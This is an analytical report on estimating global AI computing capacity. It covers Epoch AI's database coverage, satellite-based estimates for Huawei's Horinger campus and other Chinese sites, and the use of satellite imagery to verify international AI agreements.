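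Three estimates suggest that a forecaster should expect about a quarter of scheduled projects to be late even in an ordinary year, though they use different lists and definitions. Goldman's analysts found that historically 72% of data centers due within a year opened on time and 28% did not. Sightline's figure for delays in 2025 was 26%. SynMax's *Beyond the Hype*, from autumn 2025, projected delays for about 22% of the capacity due in 2025 and 2026.

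On the evidence so far, SemiAnalysis was closer on how much was being built, and SynMax was probably closer on how much would open in 2026. The popular claim that half of the year's data centers had been cancelled was wrong. Scoring the three firms properly would require each one's list of projects and dates from the start of the year, but all three sell their data and share the full lists only with clients. Sightline also had a new product to promote. In *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, an issue of its CTVC newsletter, it launched a data center service under the Currence name, claiming that roughly half of announced US capacity will never be built.

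### Epoch AI's coverage of world AI computing

Epoch AI publishes its list of sites, along with an estimate of how much it is missing. To get its coverage figure of 46% for 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), Epoch AI divides the computing capacity at tracked sites by an estimate of all the AI chips in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the chip total comes from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. An earlier calculation, in *Largest AI Data Center*, shows the steps:

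1. Tracked sites had 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation on 31 March 2026.
2. Chips take time to install, so Epoch AI assumed a three-month lag and counted only those sold by the end of 2025. They came to 20.2 million H100-equivalents.
3. Coverage was 5.2 ÷ 20.2, or 26%.

Both numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI has to guess the type of chip at many sites, which affects the numerator. The denominator depends on the sales estimates and the lag between sale and installation. If chips take six months to install, fewer were in use in March and the true coverage was above 26%.

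An analyst can estimate the world total by dividing the database's total by its coverage. At 46% coverage, the world has about 2.2 times as much AI computing as the tracked sites, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.3 times. Epoch AI's AI data centers page lists 99 sites with a combined facility power of 20.4 GW, which suggests a world total of 44 GW, with a range from 26 to 68 GW.

That range still leaves out a source of error. The coverage estimate is for computing rather than power, and older chips need more power for the same computing. In an extreme case, all the tracked sites would use GB200 servers and all the missing ones would use H100s, which need about 1.75 times as much power for the same computing. The missing sites would then use 42 GW, and the world total would be 62 GW instead of 44 GW.

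The 46% also shouldn't be applied to a single country. Most of the tracked sites are in the United States, so coverage is probably higher there than elsewhere. If the US had 70% of the world's AI computing, and the database captured 42 of those 70 percentage points plus 4 of the other 30, total coverage would be 46% but US coverage would be 60%. Dividing the tracked US capacity by 0.46 would then overestimate the country's total by about 30%.

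Changes in coverage can look like growth in computing. When Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025, it counted about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at tracked sites, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. By the end of March, the tracked total had more than doubled, while the estimate of chips sold had risen by only about a third. Coverage reached 44% in September, when Epoch AI had 86 sites. Chip sales or a fixed set of sites would give a better measure of growth.

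The sites Epoch AI is missing also differ from the ones it tracks, and many are below 100 MW. Epoch AI looks for the largest data centers first and thinks it has found nearly all of them, so its ranking should be more complete than its total. It also leaves out planned sites until construction begins, which excludes most of the speculative projects that made Sightline's share of delays so high. A delay rate based on Epoch AI's sites would therefore understate delays among announced projects.

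## Satellite images without permits: sites in China and other countries

For large US sites, Epoch AI can often check satellite images against permits, tax agreements or company filings. Similar documents for Chinese sites are harder to get from abroad. Architecture of Territory's *The Production of Cloud* (2026), a mapping project at ETH Zurich, reports problems with mapping the area around Zhangjiakou, a data center hub near Beijing. Some satellite images were too blurry to show the buildings, Google Maps showed roads running through data centers, and Baidu Maps had little information about infrastructure. *Design Studio*, from the same project, adds that some Chinese websites and databases restrict access from other countries.

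Blurry images are the easiest of these problems to solve because analysts can buy sharp ones. When documents are missing, analysts have to fill the gaps with assumptions.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much can be learned from satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the campus's power and computing capacity for Epoch AI.

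China's "East Data, West Compute" plan names the inland areas where the government wants data centers, so Epoch AI could find the Horinger site without searching the whole country. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* lists Horinger among these areas. Epoch AI looked through the major hubs and then examined the most promising sites closely. Huawei's documents describe servers at Horinger designed mainly for training and running large models.

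The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't contain powerful AI chips and left them out. An estimate based on floor area would have given them the same power as the others. That left four buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South, and Epoch AI's cooling model gives them a combined 286 MW of IT power.

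Three of the four appeared to be running. Images showed coloured blur on cooling-tower fans at all three, and water vapour above at least one tower at Building 1.

Epoch AI's database gives lower power figures, 170 MW for the three running buildings and 216 MW for all four. They appear to be lower because Epoch AI multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area (286 × 0.76 = 217).

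To estimate the number and type of chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that each building contained the chips Huawei had been selling four months before it opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together they amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

As a check, Cottier and Bye calculated that Horinger would have used 11% of all the 910C chips available by August 2026. That is plausible, but the total comes from the same sales estimates they used to choose the chips, so the check shows only that the number isn't impossibly large.

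The top of the confidence interval is almost four times the bottom, but the main conclusion holds throughout that range. Colossus 2 had about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity in November. Even if Horinger had 141,000 H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 would have had eight times as much. Horinger's rank among Chinese sites is much less certain.

### What local records could have settled

Several steps in the Horinger estimate rely on assumptions that US analysts can often replace with a document:

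| Step | What Epoch AI used | Record that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the North zone | Few cooling towers | Electrical plans in a building permit |
| Power of each building | Cooling model | Generator ratings in an air permit, or a grid connection agreement |
| Opening dates | First image with signs of running | Inspection log or occupancy certificate |
| Opening of Building 6 | Construction times of other buildings | Planned completion date in a state registration |
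| Share of racks in use | Average for the whole area | Company disclosure |
| Chip type | Huawei's sales four months earlier | Company disclosure |

Permits would therefore have improved the power estimate and the dates more than the computing estimate. The computing estimate depends heavily on the share of racks in use, and an average for the whole area may not apply to new AI buildings. The three running buildings would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100-equivalents if they were full, but only about 53,000 H100-equivalents if they were half full.

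The opening dates are uncertain because Epoch AI had only seven sharp images of the campus. Building 4 still had a crane over it on 5 March 2026 and looked operational in the next image listed, on 12 May. For Building 5, the gap between images ran from 12 May to 18 August. Epoch AI uses the later date as the opening date for both. If each building was equally likely to open on any day in its gap, these dates are late by an average of 34 days for Building 4 and 49 days for Building 5.

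The local government announced that Building 2's "completion acceptance filing" went through around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI took this as the end of construction and added three months for installing the servers to estimate an opening date of 22 December. Like a US occupancy certificate, the announcement doesn't show when the chips arrive.

The forecasts rely on even less evidence. Epoch AI's *satellite explorer* shows Building 6 under construction in August 2026. Epoch AI forecasts that it will open in February 2028, based on an average of the roughly two years that earlier buildings took and the 550 days it estimates for a similar Huawei building in Wuhu. According to one report, the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI describes that phase as unconfirmed. In the US, a site plan would at least show how many buildings the authorities had approved.

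### Similar power, different computing

Epoch AI has used the same approach at other Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* cover two campuses with roughly the same power as Horinger:

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 48,000 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 56,000 |
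| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 19,000 |

The highest power estimate is 1.3 times the lowest, but the highest computing estimate is nearly four times the lowest. Most of that difference comes from Epoch AI's assumptions about the chips, which nobody can confirm from images.

The guess about chip type is safest at Horinger, because Huawei makes its own chips. At Bayin Ulanqab, Epoch AI says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, and a mistake about the owner could lead to a mistake about the chip type. Newer chips also don't always provide more computing for the same power. Epoch AI expects Building 6 at Horinger to use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, and its projection works out to only 27,000 H100-equivalents per 100 MW.

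The power estimate for Zhangbei is also less certain, because Epoch AI lists the type of cooling as unknown. In September 2025, it judged that three buildings were running, because their chillers looked fully installed and a large substation was connected to transmission lines. The substation makes this better evidence than chillers alone, but it still shows only that the buildings could run.

Analysts can't count or measure a substation's transformers in satellite images if the substation is indoors. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some are, either because they use compact gas-insulated equipment or to reduce noise and protect the equipment from heat. Indoor substations are especially likely in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the site of the federation's Ajman case study.

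A substation's size in a satellite image is much more useful for estimating its capacity when a document gives the capacity of a similar one. At xAI's first Memphis site, the local utility had published an annotated satellite image that gave a planned substation's capacity as 150 MW. A third substation was about the same size, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's later announcement.

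Some data centers also don't look like typical ones, so a search for big, flat-roofed halls might well miss them. Huawei's largest, in Guizhou province, resembles a European town, with a clock tower and an arched bridge, according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026).

### Heim and Pilz's objection

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because they reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power consumption.

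The Federation of American Scientists reports their argument but replies that images can still verify construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity. For the first Memphis site, it cites estimates of roughly 200 to 500 MW from Epoch AI's method, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. That range includes the published figure, but it is so wide that it only weakly rebuts the argument.

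The Federation also suggests that images taken before the roof goes on might show where the rows of racks will stand. This could help estimate the number of chips, although the study doesn't include such an estimate, and the same row can hold very different numbers of chips depending on the server.

Later work has answered part of the objection:

- **Power capacity:** Epoch AI can usually estimate this to within a factor of 1.4 at a large site with visible cooling. At Colossus 2, its cooling estimate was within about 10% of the figure derived from SpaceX's securities filing.
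- **Power consumption:** Heim and Pilz are still right. No published method turns fan blur or heat into a reliable number of megawatts.
- **Chip type:** This still has to come from a disclosure or a guess about what the owner was buying.
- **Number of chips:** An analyst can calculate this from power, but only after assuming a chip type and how full the building is. The fourfold range at Horinger is a fair indication of the uncertainty.

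Heim and Pilz's argument is therefore strongest on how much computing a country has and weakest on how much power a particular site could support.

### Finding a site nobody has reported

Epoch AI's measurements at Horinger all depended on knowing the site's location. Finding an unreported data center is much harder, because the analyst has to rule out every other building that looks similar.

Even a small error rate then produces many false alarms to check. Suppose a region has 100,000 large buildings, of which 100 are data centers. If software finds all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces 999 false alarms, and only one in 11 flagged buildings is a data center. When checking a known site, the same software would be wrong at most 1% of the time.

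*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, as quoted in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The first range is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites, and both ranges predate much of the AI boom. Most of these data centers weren't for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to other uses.

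People searching for data centers also have to rule out other buildings, which Koopmanschap and Barten explain is harder for smaller sites. A 10 MW data center usually has cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which is unusual for a building of its size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At about 1 MW, a data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. Even smaller data centers may need only ordinary air conditioning, and they use about as much electricity as millions of other commercial customers each do.

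Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, based on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. In its test, the classifier found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss all four one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

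A limit in megawatts also corresponds to more computing every year. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. With Epoch AI's overheads, 10 MW of IT power supports about 6,900 actual H100s, or 12,100 H100-equivalents if the site uses Nvidia's GB200 servers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, computing that needs 10 MW today would need about 1 MW in five years.

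Chip sales can help put an upper limit on how much computing might be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to an owner. They expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose, since a million H100-equivalents is nearly as much as Colossus 2 had in November. It could also fail, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is.

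### Checking international agreements

Some researchers want countries to agree on limits to AI development, and each country would need a way to check that the others were complying. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for such agreements or for verifying them, and six include satellite surveillance. A country can use satellites without the other side's permission, which is a clear advantage over inspections.

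In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses satellite images to check what governments say about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. They suggest that countries could also promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the START nuclear arms treaty.

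The IAEA comparison is most convincing for declared sites. If a government declares a 100 MW data center with four buildings, images can show whether a fifth is going up or whether the cooling could support 300 MW. The evidence from Horinger suggests that such checks would work reasonably well for large sites, even without local permits. Confirming that a country has declared all its sites would also require searching for unknown ones.

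Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for that search because computing equipment gives off so much heat. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also include infrared and say images would be especially useful combined with inspections of suspicious sites. But factories produce heat too, and the public thermal images of data centers so far come from sites that people already knew about, so they don't show how many false alarms a search would produce.

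Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, likewise expect satellites to spot large data centers by their appearance, heat and power lines. Under their draft agreement, inspectors would then have to visit a suspected site to check whether it contained AI chips and how many.

Their draft also shows that satellites are far from enough. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, it would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the smallest site they think satellites can reliably find. Other proposals set higher limits. One would prohibit systems above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision. A data center that size would need roughly 40 to 70 MW with Nvidia chips, so satellites would have a good chance of finding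 it unless someone deliberately hid it.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than rely on finding data centers. Developers may be able to train one model across many smaller sites, so a rule that covered only the largest sites could miss a violation. Fewer than 20 factories make the necessary chips, so production is easier to monitor than thousands of buildings. They also recommend monitoring data center construction, and think it may be sufficient for domestic regulation, where a determined effort to hide a site is less likely.

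Koopmanschap and Barten similarly recommend using satellite images as a first filter for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and other evidence to confirm the results. If countries tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a deliberately concealed site could escape detection even if it had 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

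Many of the proposed rules also limit how the computers are used, for example by capping the size of a training run. A data center training a prohibited model can look the same as one answering customers' questions, so checking those rules would require inspectors, records or equipment inside the building.
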